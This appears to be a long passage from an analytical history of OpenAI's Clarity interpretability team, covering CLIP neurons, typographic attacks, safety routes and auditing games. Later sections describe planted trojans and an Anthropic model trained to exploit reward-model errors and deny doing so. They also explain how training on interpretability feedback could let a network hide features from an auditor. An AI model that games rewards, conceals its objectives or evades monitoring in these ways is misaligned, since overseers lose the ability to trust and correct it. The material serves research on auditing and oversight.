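Four of the six people who wrote *Zoom In* also helped apply the team's methods to a network with a very different task. In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied an agent that plays CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character runs and jumps towards a coin while avoiding saws and moving enemies. The game generates a new layout for every level. The agent learned by reinforcement learning, trying actions and receiving a reward when it reached the coin.

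At each moment, the network receives one image of 64 by 64 pixels. It produces a probability for each possible action and an estimate of how likely the agent is to finish the level. The researchers grouped the activations in the third of five convolutional layers into a few features and used attribution to see how each feature affected the estimate. They found features for coins, saws and enemies, among other objects.

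This explained some of the agent's mistakes. At one point its estimate rose from 95% to 98% because it mistook a curved yellow-brown shape in the background for a coin. At another point the estimate fell from 94% to 85%, mainly because the agent mistook its own crouching character for a saw.

The researchers then used these findings to make a prediction. They edited the weights by hand to remove the agent's response to saws, which should have made it run into saws more often without affecting how it dealt with other dangers. A second edit did the same for enemies moving left. They tested each version on 10,000 levels and counted the percentage that the agent failed for each reason:

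| Version | Saw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Other or several causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Edited to ignore saws | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Edited to ignore enemies moving left | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |
| Original, with saws made invisible | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

Failures caused by saws rose about 34-fold, while other failures hardly changed. This is good evidence that the feature does what the researchers thought. The second edit was less precise, since collisions with enemies moving right also rose eightfold. The researchers point out that enemies can change direction, which may explain some of the increase.

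The last row of the table shows that the explanation was incomplete. An agent that couldn't see saws at all would fail on 32.20% of levels because of them. The edit therefore caused only (12.76 − 0.37) / (32.20 − 0.37), or about 39%, of the increase in failures that complete blindness would cause. Further attempts reached no more than about 50% without harming the agent's other abilities. *Understanding RL Vision* concludes that the network must have other ways of detecting saws, which an auditor who stopped at the saw feature would have missed.

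The team's other methods transferred less well. Feature visualization produced only clouds of colour beyond the first layer, even after the researchers tried many variations, so they used images from the game instead. The early layers seemed to contain mostly memorized arrangements of colour. The game has only a handful of visual patterns, so the network could recognize them without learning about shapes in general.

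The researchers suspected that networks learn interpretable features only when their training is varied enough. They trained new agents on between 100 and 100,000 levels, with two agents for each number. Two researchers then judged how many of each agent's features made sense. The averages were:

| Levels used in training | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New levels completed | 63% | 74% | 97% | 99% |
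| Features judged interpretable | 20% | 14% | 68% | 84% |

The trend is strong, but the judgements were subjective. For one agent trained on 100 levels, one researcher judged 52.5% of the features interpretable and the other 8.75%. The researchers could sometimes guess how many levels an agent had trained on, and they stopped judging once the trend seemed clear. Hilton and colleagues called the hypothesis "highly unproven".

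### Neurons for people and ideas

The second extension covered CLIP, OpenAI's network for images and captions. In 2005, neuroscientists reported a neuron in a human patient that responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, drawings of her and her written name. Goh and colleagues found similar neurons in CLIP. One responds to photographs of Spider-Man, drawings of him and the word "spider". By comparison, a face neuron in InceptionV1 responds to photographs of faces but not significantly to drawings or text.

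They examined a neuron for Donald Trump in more detail by labelling about 650 images that activated it to different degrees. More than 90% of the images with the strongest activations, above 30 standard deviations, were related to Trump. Photographs of Mike Pence, his vice president, produced weaker activations. The neuron therefore responds to Trump and, less strongly, to things associated with him in the training data.

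Such associations can be harmful. OpenAI reported a neuron for the Middle East that was associated with terrorism, and another that responded both to dark-skinned people and to gorillas. Looking inside a network can reveal links like these that a test of accuracy might miss. But finding a biased neuron doesn't show how often it affects the network's answers.

Later work casts doubt on how well single neurons explain CLIP. Goh and colleagues had judged 76% of the neurons they sampled interpretable, mostly by looking at what activated each one. *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP* instead measured how each neuron affects the output through later parts of the network, and found that each corresponds to several concepts, often unrelated ones such as ships and cars. Both results can be true if a neuron's strongest activations have one clear cause and its weaker ones have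 others. In that case, the 76% figure overstates how much a researcher knows about a neuron after seeing what activates it most.

### Fooling CLIP with written labels

If the same neuron responds to an object and to its name, writing the name on a picture of something else might change the network's answer. Goh and colleagues confirmed this with handwritten labels on everyday objects, then tested it on 1,000 ImageNet photographs by adding a word in eight places. After the word "pizza" was written all over a photograph of a Chihuahua, for example, the network labeled it "pizza" with a probability of 83.7%.

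| Added text | Label the researchers aimed for | Pixels changed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| "trash" | Waste container | 7.6% | 95.4% |
| "shark" | Great white shark | 8.3% | 62.2% |
| "meow" | Siamese cat | 8.4% | 46.5% |
| Three dollar signs | Piggy bank | 7.0% | 36.4% |

The most successful attack worked on 97% of photographs. Anyone can carry out such an attack with a pen, without access to the network's weights.

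Interpretability deserves part of the credit for the discovery of these attacks. The researchers found the attacks for waste containers, Siamese cats and piggy banks by looking for neurons sensitive to text. They found others, including "shark" and "pizza", by trying short ImageNet labels one after another. In their list of contributions, Goh and colleagues also credit Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, with first noticing that it was learning to read and with proposing the attacks. Studying the neurons helped the researchers explain why the attacks work and find some that a list of labels would not have contained, such as the dollar signs.

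Newer systems that combine images and language still have this weakness, and Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of photographs with misleading text to measure it. *Towards Mechanistic Defenses Against Typographic Attacks in CLIP* (2025) presents a defence that changes how the network handles text, without retraining the network. It improved robustness by up to 19.6% on a version of ImageNet with added text.

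### Which features recur

The CLIP study also provides evidence on universality, because Goh and colleagues compared several versions of the network. Every version had a neuron for Trump and one for Australia, but only some had one for the United Kingdom. Which people and places get their own neuron seems to depend partly on chance and partly on the training data. The researchers thought there would probably also have been a neuron for Hillary Clinton if OpenAI had collected the data in 2016 instead of 2019.

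A network can recognize a place, such as San Francisco, without having a neuron for it, so comparing networks neuron by neuron can make them look more different than they are. In versions without a neuron for the United Kingdom, a neuron for Europe seemed to represent it.

Networks also share some larger structures. AlexNet has two parallel branches, one of which learned mostly black-and-white Gabor filters and the other mostly colour detectors. Voss and colleagues found similar specialisation in later layers and in a wide range of other models.

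Universality is best supported for simple visual features in networks that learn from varied photographs. For high-low frequency detectors, the circuit that builds them also recurs across networks. The evidence that features recur across tasks is weaker, because the CoinRun agent apparently learned colour patterns instead of general shape detectors. Features in later layers depend too much on the training data for a single periodic table of visual features to cover them all.

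Almost all of this evidence comes from networks that process images, so it can't show whether two language models learn the same features. *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers* (2023) gave image input to a language model trained only on text, and found neurons inside it that responded to what the images showed. Changing the activity of these neurons could remove a concept from the model's caption. This suggests that a network can use some of the same neurons for images as for text, even if it learned only from text, but it doesn't show that another language model would have matching neurons.

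### Whether better networks are easier to understand

In 2019 Olah expected networks to become easier to interpret as they became more capable, up to a point, though they might become harder to interpret even if the same features kept appearing. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* describes a curve he liked to draw of a model's interpretability against its capability.

The curve starts high because very simple models are easy to understand. In a linear regression, for example, each coefficient directly shows how much one input matters. The curve falls as models become more complicated but still lack the capacity to represent the concepts they need, so they rely on confused approximations. It rises again as models become strong enough to represent those concepts properly. It peaks at around human ability, then falls as models begin to use concepts that are clear but unfamiliar to people.

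The rising part matters most for safety because it would mean that interpretability becomes easier just as AI systems become capable enough to be dangerous, and stays useful until they are somewhat beyond human level. The post offers little evidence for this, mainly Olah's impression that InceptionV1 was easier to interpret than the older and weaker AlexNet. Its writer thought the final fall might not happen if people had AI systems to help them understand the unfamiliar concepts.

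Zimmermann had helped run the earlier tests of feature visualization. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023), he and his colleagues measured how well people could understand individual units in nine vision models, using the two most common methods of explaining them. Neither larger models nor larger training sets made the units easier to understand, and the newest models appeared less interpretable than older ones.

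This is the most direct evidence against the rising part of the curve, and it is better than one researcher's comparison of two networks. But the study tested single units, so a network that stored clear concepts as combinations of neurons would have scored badly. People can also do fairly well on tests of this kind by elimination, as Colin and colleagues found, and this could hide real differences between models.

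OpenAI's own extensions gave mixed evidence for Olah's curve. CLIP was far more capable than InceptionV1 and had neurons for much more abstract ideas, as the curve would predict. But the researchers had trouble getting feature visualization to work on the largest CLIP models and didn't know why. In CoinRun, the agents that coped best with new levels also had the most interpretable features. However, all the agents had the same task, and the better ones had trained on more levels, so the experiment can't separate the effect of ability from that of varied training.

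Olah's conjecture doesn't specify which kind of ability determines a model's place on the curve. Some networks classify ImageNet photographs about as well as people do but are nowhere near human ability in most other respects. If interpretability fell in the newest vision models, that could therefore count either as evidence against the conjecture or as the decline it predicts after the peak.

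## The recorded reasons for working apart from oversight research

Olah's conjecture gives a reason to study the insides of networks, but not a reason to do so in a separate team, and OpenAI seems never to have explained that choice in public. Its statements deal with the purpose of the research. For instance, OpenAI hoped that Microscope would help other researchers understand complicated networks. In March 2021, Fortune (2021) quoted Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, as saying that networks might have "hidden vulnerabilities that are not apparent from testing". That is a good reason to look inside them, but it would apply equally if the oversight researchers did the work.

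Outsiders described two groups. In September 2019, *Paul Christiano on the safety of future AI systems* (Bergal, 2019) placed Christiano, the researcher behind amplification, on OpenAI's "safety team". Less than two months later, *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety* introduced Olah as the leader of the Clarity team. Neither description shows who managed whom or how often the groups met, and Clarity may have belonged to a larger safety department.

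The remaining evidence is testimony, mostly from Olah, who by 2021 was working for a competitor, and from the forum post about his views by the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger.

### A programme that came from Google

In *Chris Olah on working at top AI labs without an undergrad degree*, an 80,000 Hours podcast interview from 2021, Olah said that after a few years at Google he had formed a "very idiosyncratic" idea of how to do interpretability research and wanted to build a group around it. He also wanted the group to share its findings as it went along, since he saw no downside to being open about this kind of work. His manager and Jeff Dean supported him, but they all agreed that Google probably wasn't the best place for the plan, so Olah went to OpenAI and founded Clarity there.

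If this is right, Olah brought his own research programme to OpenAI, and nobody there took interpretability away from the oversight researchers. The explanation fits the dates, because Olah and Schubert had already worked together on the same network at Google, but it relies on a founder's memory of his own motives. Dario Amodei, who later led Anthropic, also remembers Olah as one of the first people to attempt a systematic programme of this kind, though he warns that what he saw at Google, OpenAI and Anthropic influences his account.

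Olah and Amodei had been friends since about 2012. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper they wrote with Christiano and others, listed scalable oversight among its five problems. Olah therefore knew the case for oversight research well when he chose to work on interpretability instead.

### Whether an explanation is true or useful

The groups also approached safety differently. In the other half of the 2021 interview, 80,000 Hours' *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, Olah said he had no very confident view of what the safety problem was. He said he had often been wrong about machine learning, and he thought theorizing in advance could easily lead people astray. He preferred to study real systems and find out how they might be unsafe.

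Christiano instead worked backward from a goal. In 80,000 Hours' *Paul Christiano on how OpenAI is developing real solutions*, he defined alignment as building AI systems that try to do what people want. He then asked what abilities researchers would need for this in five, ten or twenty years, and what they should do now to develop them.

This difference affects what counts as a result. *Zoom In* described interpretability as a field without agreed methods or standards. Machine learning researchers tended to want a benchmark that would score each method, while human-computer interaction researchers preferred experiments with users. The Clarity team proposed studying a network as a biologist studies an organism, by making falsifiable claims about it. For example, someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what will change when its weights are edited.

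An oversight researcher needs explanations that help a supervisor judge better, and such explanations are not always true. A correct account of 400 weights may not help someone who has only a minute to decide, while a simple, false story may help that person guess right on ordinary cases. Borowski and colleagues tested how useful the Clarity team's pictures were and found photographs more useful. The team's hand-built curve detectors were an attempt at a true explanation.

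This rigour limited the scope of the research. Olah and colleagues acknowledged that claims about circuits are much smaller than claims about a whole model's behaviour, and they could only hope to build the larger claims out of the smaller ones. A supervisor needs the larger claims, so it would have been awkward to run interpretability and oversight research as one project in 2019, though people with different standards of proof can still work in the same team.

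### Distill and its community

Olah also credited the ideas to people outside OpenAI. In a comment under *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, he called the post a fairly accurate description of his views and said that anything in them that seemed new to alignment researchers owed more to a separate community, loosely gathered around *Distill*, than to him. Not everyone in that community shared his views on safety.

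*Distill* was an attempt to change what machine learning researchers were rewarded for. According to Hubinger, academic careers depended on conference papers, which reviewers judged mainly by whether they set a new record on a benchmark. A clear explanation or an interactive diagram did little for its author's career. Olah wanted the journal to publish work in whatever form suited it, while still giving universities a citable article in a proper journal.

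By 2021 he thought much of this reasoning had been wrong. He had believed that a lack of reward mainly kept people from writing good explanations, but the larger obstacle was that such work is hard. Few people will write a tutorial instead of an ordinary paper to advance their careers if the tutorial takes five times the effort. He had also overestimated how many institutions the journal could persuade, because flexible ones would credit good work wherever it appeared and traditional ones found *Distill* too strange to count.

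Running the journal was expensive, and it brought accusations of corruption because its editors published their own work there. Olah attributed this to the small size of the field, since nearly everyone who made interactive papers either helped run *Distill* or knew someone who did. But the complaint had some basis, because the circuits articles had the lightest outside review of the group's publications. Olah was proud that the journal had helped many other people produce interactive papers. He was also glad to have had it as an example and a place to experiment, for instance with a series of papers in which researchers discussed a disputed result instead of reviewing it in private. *Distill* went on hiatus in 2021.

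*Distill* gave the Clarity team readers and collaborators who had little to do with oversight. Olah also hoped to recruit neuroscientists and systems biologists, who knew how to study circuits and would find experiments on artificial networks much easier to run. All this made it easy for the team to work apart, but it can't be the main reason for the arrangement at OpenAI, since the journal already existed when Olah was at Google.

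### Four routes to safety

A better reason for keeping the work separate would be that it could succeed even if human feedback failed. Hubinger's post gives the fullest record of how Olah thought interpretability might make advanced AI safer. It lists four routes in Olah's order of importance, and they differ a good deal in how much they depend on oversight:

| Route | What has to be true | Relation to oversight |
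|---|---|---|
| Auditing | The tools find flaws reliably, and the model isn't hiding flaws from them | Can work where human feedback has failed |
| Deliberate design | Understanding produces models as good as those from trial and error | Separate, but someone still has to decide what the model should aim for |
| Feedback on reasoning | The tools show the model's real reasons, even after training on what they show | Part of oversight |
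| Microscope AI | A model is safe to train if it only predicts, and people can extract what it knows | Needs no human feedback on the model's answers |

Auditing means inspecting a finished model before anyone uses it. Olah called this a mulligan, the golf term for a second try at a bad shot. If the developer finds that the model has learned a dangerous stand-in for the intended goal, they discard it and train another. Ideally, they would also inspect weaker models along the way to find such problems early.

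This argument does not depend on how the developer trained the model, so an audit could catch a mistake that human feedback had missed. How much protection the audit adds depends on whether the two methods miss the same flaws. Suppose human feedback leaves a dangerous flaw in one model out of ten, and an audit misses half of all dangerous flaws. If the flaws that get past human feedback are no harder than others to see inside a network, one model in twenty would have a dangerous flaw that both methods miss. If they are the hardest to see, the figure could be as high as one in ten, and the audit would add no protection.

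Olah's argument also has an explicit limit, which is that the model must not be actively deceiving the tools. Within that limit, Clarity wanted audits that would find any problem reliably and not by luck. It measured progress with auditing games, in which one researcher changed a network so that, for example, it labelled any image containing both a dog and a cat as a rifle. Another researcher then had to work out the change from the network's insides, without looking at its errors. (The results of such games belong with the later tests of auditing.)

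Researchers would work out why a model succeeds or fails and design the next one accordingly, instead of relying on the usual trial and error. Olah also expected attitudes to change, because understanding part of a model might make researchers more worried about the rest. Similarly, people who have only seen bridges made by piling up wood may not realize what could go wrong with a bigger one, but once they have seen an engineer analyse a structure, a bridge without such an analysis looks alarming.

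This approach could reduce accidents without any human feedback, but it doesn't determine what goal a system should have. For example, engineers who know how to build a system that maximizes clicks still have to decide whether they want such a system.

### Feedback on a model's reasoning

In the third route, interpretability directly improves oversight. Hubinger quotes a passage from *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, which Olah and his colleagues wrote at Google in 2018. They called learning from human feedback a very promising approach, but noted that a model may have a flaw that rarely shows in the situations where people are judging it. If people could also see how the model reached a decision and give feedback on that, they might train it to make good decisions "for the right reasons". Olah compared this to teachers asking students to show their work.

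Months before Clarity existed, its future leader was already presenting interpretability as a way to improve human feedback. The passage suggests that he didn't see the two as competing approaches.

It also contains a warning. Training a model to look right in an interface "may lead to the model fooling us". The mechanism is simple enough to write down. Suppose training minimizes

total loss = error on the labels + λ × penalty for bad reasons

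where people set the penalty after looking at the interface, and λ is its weight. Take the network that treated noodles as evidence for a wok. People penalize it whenever the interface shows a noodle detector contributing to that label. The network could stop using noodles altogether, but noodles really do help to identify woks in the training photographs, so its error would rise by, say, 0.05. Or it could spread the noodle feature thinly over many neurons, none of them active enough for the interface to display. The penalty is zero in both cases, and the second network has the lower total loss. Training would favour it, although nobody intended any deception.

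An auditor who later used the same interface would not see noodles either. Feedback on reasoning can therefore make the first route, auditing, less reliable, and a developer who wanted to use both would have to keep some tools out of training.

Clarity was also working on what it called model diffing, which aimed to describe the differences between two models in terms of concepts, since a list of changed weights would mean little to anyone. Hubinger thought an overseer could use this to follow a model through training. If a new version of a 10,000-neuron network differed from the last in only 200 neurons, the overseer could concentrate on those 200. But this would require a reliable way to match features between versions, and the activation atlas team had found it hard to learn anything from the atlases of two slightly different networks.

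### Microscope AI

The fourth route is to train a model to predict data, use interpretability tools to find out what it has learned, and let people decide what to do with the knowledge. This avoids building an AI system that acts. Cammarata coined the term "microscope AI", and Olah traced the idea largely to Carter and the writer and researcher Michael Nielsen. Olah liked to illustrate it with Google Translate. Users ordinarily just get a translation, but with a microscope they could study everything the system had learned about the two languages in order to translate.

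High-low frequency detectors were perhaps a very small example, since Olah and colleagues had not expected such a feature and found it by studying a network.

A microscope needs no human feedback on its answers, because nobody acts on them. Olah also thought that agents trained by reinforcement learning could go wrong in many more ways than models trained only to predict. Other contributors to the discussion were less sure that prediction was safe. One of them, Ofer, argued that developers still have to train a microscope, and that training rewards it for correct answers, much like any other model. The researcher Steven Byrnes thought a microscope's real safety feature was that it would not consider what its outputs would cause people to do. He considered it an open question whether any training method could guarantee this.

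Daniel Filan, another AI safety researcher, reviewed the post about a year later and proposed Go as a test case. Programs stronger than AlphaGo, the system that had beaten the best human players, were by then freely available. Players had learned a lot from the programs' moves and their estimates of who was winning. As far as Filan knew, nobody had learned anything new about Go from looking inside the programs, despite some attempts to visualize their workings. Researchers didn't even know whether the programs used the existing mathematical theory of the endgame. Filan acknowledged that people might not have tried hard enough. Even so, Go is about as favourable a case as possible, because the programs clearly contain knowledge that people lack.

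Olah mostly agreed that microscopes would lose out to agents, which can act faster and without waiting for people to study them. He kept some hope that the field might change direction, or that a developer with a long lead could take the time to use the slower method. In 2021 he said he preferred the microscope idea partly for aesthetic reasons. He was therefore betting least on the route that needed the least human oversight, and the case for a separate safety bet rests mainly on auditing.

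### What oversight researchers wanted from interpretability

Better answers alone could not solve one problem with Christiano's approach, amplification, in which a person supervises an AI with the help of several copies of it. Christiano told 80,000 Hours that he hoped the person and the copies together would always stay smarter than the system in training. But by the end, the person does very little and the copies do most of the supervising.

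An overseer that is smarter than an AI can still lack the information it needs to judge the AI's work. Suppose an AI is asked to write an original story and copies one that the overseer has never read. The overseer may give the story full marks, because only the AI has the information that would reveal the copying. To judge the output properly, the overseer needs to know enough about how the AI produced it, a problem Christiano called informed oversight. Looking inside the model is one possible way to find out.

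Christiano gave a harder example in the interview, in which an AI recommends a design for a particle accelerator and supports it with a physics argument that nobody can follow. People can approve the design and see what happens, or they can refuse anything they don't understand, which means "permanently foreclosing some large space of possible things your AI could do". A tool that showed what the AI was trying to achieve with the design would give people another option, even if they still couldn't follow the physics.

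Bergal reports that Christiano was relatively optimistic about using interpretability to check inner alignment, or whether a trained system pursues the goal that its training rewarded. He disagreed on this with researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit with a more pessimistic view of AI safety.

Hubinger thought feedback on reasoning could greatly help with informed oversight. He also thought informed oversight could help with such feedback, since AI assistants might let an overseer understand models whose concepts were too strange for an unaided person.

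The two lines of research were therefore more closely connected in theory than the teams were in practice, and oversight depended more on interpretability than the reverse. An audit could still be useful if human feedback failed, but if interpretability failed, oversight researchers would lose one of the better ways to solve a problem they already knew they had. There was still a practical reason to develop the tools separately first, because an overseer who trains a model on what a tool displays needs good evidence beforehand that the tool is right.

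### Faithfulness, scale and security

All four routes assume that people can understand a network well enough. Olah imagined translating a whole network into readable code, even if the result was as long as the Linux kernel. In the comments, the computer engineer Wei Dai asked what it would mean for such a translation to be faithful. An exact match seemed impossible to him because a network works with continuous quantities and ordinary code works with discrete steps, and he didn't see how a looser match would work either.

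Goh replied as a member of Clarity, though not on Olah's behalf. He wrote that exact agreement was nearly impossible because computers round numbers. The team wanted something effectively identical, and his working definition was a version of the network that could replace the original with no loss of accuracy. This version could round weights and leave out any that didn't affect accuracy. He saw no great difficulty in understanding code full of numbers, since people already understand numerical algorithms.

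This is a strict standard for a scientific explanation, and the team never came close to meeting it for a whole network, but it is too weak for an audit. Suppose someone has planted a fault that changes the network's answer on one image in a million. A test set of 50,000 images would contain an average of 0.05 affected images, so a translation without the fault would probably score exactly the same as the original. The weights that produce the fault would also appear to have no effect on accuracy, so Goh's definition would allow researchers to leave them out, and the translation would omit the fault the auditor was looking for. To be useful in an audit, the translation would also have to match the original on rare and deliberately strange inputs.

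The circuits articles had by then shown that people could learn something real about a network by inspecting its neurons and weights by hand. Filan's main objection was to this method, which he called "an approach that I do not expect to scale". He also doubted that clear concepts inside a model would be easy to find. People have concepts that other people understand, but neuroscientists still can't read those concepts off the wiring of a brain. In his view, anyone with only the public evidence would have to take the researchers' optimism on trust.

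Olah conceded much of this in 2021. He told 80,000 Hours that the largest circuit anyone had carefully understood had about 50,000 parameters, while the largest language models had hundreds of billions, at least two million times as many. He hoped to narrow the gap by using patterns that recur throughout a network, such as rotated copies of a curve detector, which can make a circuit about ten times simpler or more. A tenfold reduction would still leave a factor of at least 200,000. He also suggested studying larger structures, with circuits as a foundation, and assigning far more people to audits if the stakes were high enough.

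Olah also responded to critics who kept telling him that the next kind of model would be different because it was larger, used language, or made plans. He thought the concern was reasonable, but wrote that in 2013 many people had thought it impossible to understand even vision models, and he worried that critics were moving the goalposts. His argument is fair, but the fact that confident pessimists were wrong about one kind of network is only weak evidence about the next. Olah acknowledged that he was probably driven more by the beauty of the subject than by optimism.

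Ben Pace, one of the forum's administrators, raised a different problem, that even a complete translation might not make a system safe. Programmers who inherit a large piece of software can read every line and still find it very hard to secure if its makers didn't design it with security in mind. Pace also asked how the Clarity team thought AI would go wrong, and what features of a transparent system would let people find the danger and remove it. The thread contains no answer from the team. Olah's later remark that he had no confident view of the safety problem suggests that the team may not have had an agreed answer.

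Pace's objection is stronger against some routes than others. An auditor who finds a dangerous flaw can reject the model without knowing how to repair it. Deliberate design requires much more, because designers have to use their understanding to build a system that works safely.

### Whether interpretability speeds up AI

Olah accepted that understanding models better might also help researchers build more powerful ones sooner, but he expected the benefits to outweigh the harm. As Hubinger reports the argument, the outcome depends on whether deliberate design can beat automated methods that try many designs and keep the best. If it can, AI advances faster, but the field also adopts a safer way of working. Otherwise, interpretability doesn't speed up AI, and researchers can still use it to audit models.

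A commenter called Raemon was wary of so neat an argument and raised a possibility it leaves out, that partial understanding might be enough to make an AI system powerful but not reliable. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher, thought this worry needed too many assumptions. In most of engineering, people who understand their materials build things that do what they want, and Shah saw no reason to start by assuming that AI would be an exception.

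Byrnes distinguished understanding what a particular trained model is doing from understanding why one design learns better than another. He expected the first to help safety a great deal, and the second mostly to make AI more powerful. Olah replied that many people expected the first to lead to the second. A researcher learns little more from an ordinary experiment than whether the error went up or down, which is one or two bits of information. Looking inside the model could provide far more. In InceptionV1, for instance, the neurons for three-dimensional curvature all form in one place, which suggests where to add neurons to improve how the network handles shape.

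But the example also showed that interpretability was far from speeding up AI development. While Olah's group was working towards that suggestion, someone else had added layers more or less at random, tried a dozen other changes, and produced a much better network. He could think of no better example of interpretability research improving a model than earlier work on checkerboard patterns in generated images. He wrote that he would be more cautious if interpretability already seemed to be accelerating AI.

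Olah had also asked respected researchers at leading laboratories what would make them care about interpretability. Nearly all wanted it to give them concrete steps for improving their models. The field would therefore probably grow fastest once it became useful for building more powerful AI, which is also when the objection would start to matter. His argument depends on the safety benefits arriving at the same time, but a company in a hurry could use the improved design and skip the audit.

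### The case against nearly all the routes

In August 2023, a forum essay called *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* criticized the whole range of arguments that interpretability would make AI safer. It has the highest score of the many later posts that link to Hubinger's. Filan had already shown that such criticism is strongest when it questions whether people can understand powerful models at all, because if they can't, it doesn't matter how many uses that understanding would have.

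Olah had given a partial reply two years earlier, when he told 80,000 Hours how interpretability might help even if it fell short. In the best case, people would understand everything in a powerful system and know that it was safe. Failing that, they might understand one important part, such as the part that reasons about other people, and check whether the system was manipulating them. If even that was too hard, the tools might catch some problems some of the time. Each problem caught would give developers another try, and a record of problems in weaker models would help society judge how dangerous stronger ones were likely to be.

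This reply makes the programme harder to refute, since almost any success would count. It also concedes a lot, because a tool that sometimes finds a flaw can show that a model is dangerous, but a clean result means little unless the auditor knows how often the tool misses flaws. Measuring the miss rate requires models with known flaws, which usually means planting them.

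## Tests of interpretability as an independent check on models

In the Clarity team's auditing game, one researcher planted a flaw in a network and another had to find it by examining the network's internals. The game was a way to measure how often an audit misses a flaw. The auditor could not look at error cases, because spotting a few wrong labels would not test the interpretability tools.

The flaw in the team's example of a sabotaged network, which labels images with both a dog and a cat as rifles, is harder to detect than it looks. Suppose the saboteur adds a unit that outputs max(0, dog + cat − 1) and connects it to the "rifle" label. The unit stays at zero for any photograph of only dogs or only cats, so an auditor who studies the network's responses to one animal at a time will find nothing wrong.

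The team doesn't seem to have published the results of any of its games. In his review of *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, Filan wrote that it would be good to know how the auditors had done, but no one answered in the comment thread. The evidence on auditing therefore comes from later experiments by other groups, including Anthropic.

### Trojans in an image classifier

The closest public equivalent for image networks came from Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*. They retrained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet after altering or relabelling a small share of the photographs. The network learned twelve trojans, which are hidden rules that link a trigger to a wrong label:

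| Kind of trigger | Example | How often the four triggers of this kind worked |
|---|---|---|
| Small patch pasted into the photograph | Smiley emoji, labelled "bullfrog" | 92–98% |
| Style applied to the whole photograph | Elephant skin, labelled "ice cream" | 82–100% |
| Object that is naturally in the scene | Fork, labelled "cicada" | 31–43% |

Accuracy on clean photographs fell by only 2.9 percentage points, and an ordinary test set reveals a trojan only if it contains the trigger.

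The researchers first tested 16 attribution tools on photographs that already contained a trigger patch. Most still struggled to locate the patch better than a simple edge detector did.

They then tested nine methods that make or select pictures to show what triggers a label. Of ten groups of 100 people, nine each saw the pictures from one method, and the tenth saw all of them. For each trojan, participants chose the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. No single method helped people find the trojans more than half the time, and none worked for the style triggers. The group that saw all the pictures did best, though not by a statistically significant margin.

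Feature visualization had mixed results. The Clarity team's usual version, which uses Fourier coordinates, was among the worst methods. Another version, which Olah and Schubert had also helped develop, was among the best. It generates the image with a small network, which restricts the search differently. Pictures of the label's own neuron helped more than pictures of the ten inner neurons that most increased the label's score. Casper and colleagues suggest that a network usually recognizes a trigger through several neurons together, and that pictures of single neurons add distractions.

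The other successful methods came from research on adversarial attacks. One searches a collection of natural images for those that activate the network the same way an optimized patch does. It could automatically reproduce pasted-image attacks that people had found by hand, as the atlas researchers had found the baseball attack.

In some ways this test was easier than the 2019 game. The researchers already knew which label each trojan produced, and participants chose from eight possible answers. A real auditor would have a thousand labels to check and no such list. But the participants were members of the public who saw only pictures, whereas a Clarity researcher could have traced the weights into "cicada" and tested a guess with photographs of forks. The experiment shows that pictures alone make a weak audit, but it did not test how well close study of the weights would have done.

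### A language model with a hidden objective

In March 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic published *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, which extended the game to language models. The flaw they planted was a failure of human feedback. They trained a language model to exploit errors in reward models, which are scoring rules learned from people's choices, and to conceal that it was doing so.

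The researchers first trained the model on invented documents describing about 50 supposed errors, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes or for answers that end with film recommendations. They then trained it to act on most of these errors and to deny doing so. They left a few out of this second stage to see whether the model would also exploit errors it had only read about.

Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive*, three teams had the model's weights and a sample of its training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only send the model messages and read its replies, and it failed despite extensive efforts.

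The successful teams had both the model's weights and a sample of its training data, so their success can't be credited to interpretability alone. The data may have mattered more, because the sample contained some of the invented documents, which looked obviously suspicious. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* calls the game great work but notes that some solutions amounted to "a fancy semantic search", which finds documents by meaning. To separate the two advantages, the researchers would have needed one team with weights but no data and another with data but no weights.

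Even Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, claimed only that several teams succeeded and that "some of them" used interpretability tools productively, in *The Urgency of Interpretability*.

Researchers could also expose the model without looking inside it. When Marks and colleagues had it continue a third-person text about an assistant's strange behaviour, 11.4% of the continuations revealed something about the errors. If attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of twenty would do so is 1 − 0.886²⁰, or about 91%. The fourth team's failure therefore doesn't show that the objective was undetectable from outside.

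In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) built a similar model from Llama 3.3 70B, whose weights are public. Their model revealed its secret less often, and the third-person trick almost never worked. They then examined it with a sparse autoencoder and found that one of the 20 most active features fired when the model showed habits it had learned from the documents, such as adding film recommendations or unnecessary decimal places.

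That was encouraging because the autoencoder had not been trained on the planted documents, unlike the one in the original game. But the researchers already knew the secret. In ordinary models the same feature responds mostly to chemistry and technology, so an auditor who found it might have ignored it. The researchers did not run a blind game and said they were unsure whether the feature would have helped.

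### AI systems as auditors

Human teams can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an AI system that played the Marks game repeatedly, using conversation, data search and interpretability tools. It won 13% of the time. Pooling the findings of many runs raised this to 42%, partly because the system tended to stick to its first idea within a single run. Anthropic considered both interpretability and data search key to winning. But it had used this game to develop the system, so the system may win less often on other models.

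*Pando* (2026) identifies a general problem with such comparisons, which it calls the elicitation confounder. If an auditor can ask unlimited questions, the model often reveals the hidden information, which makes it hard to tell what the interpretability tools contributed. One remedy is to give the same auditor different tools and see how much each adds to conversation alone.

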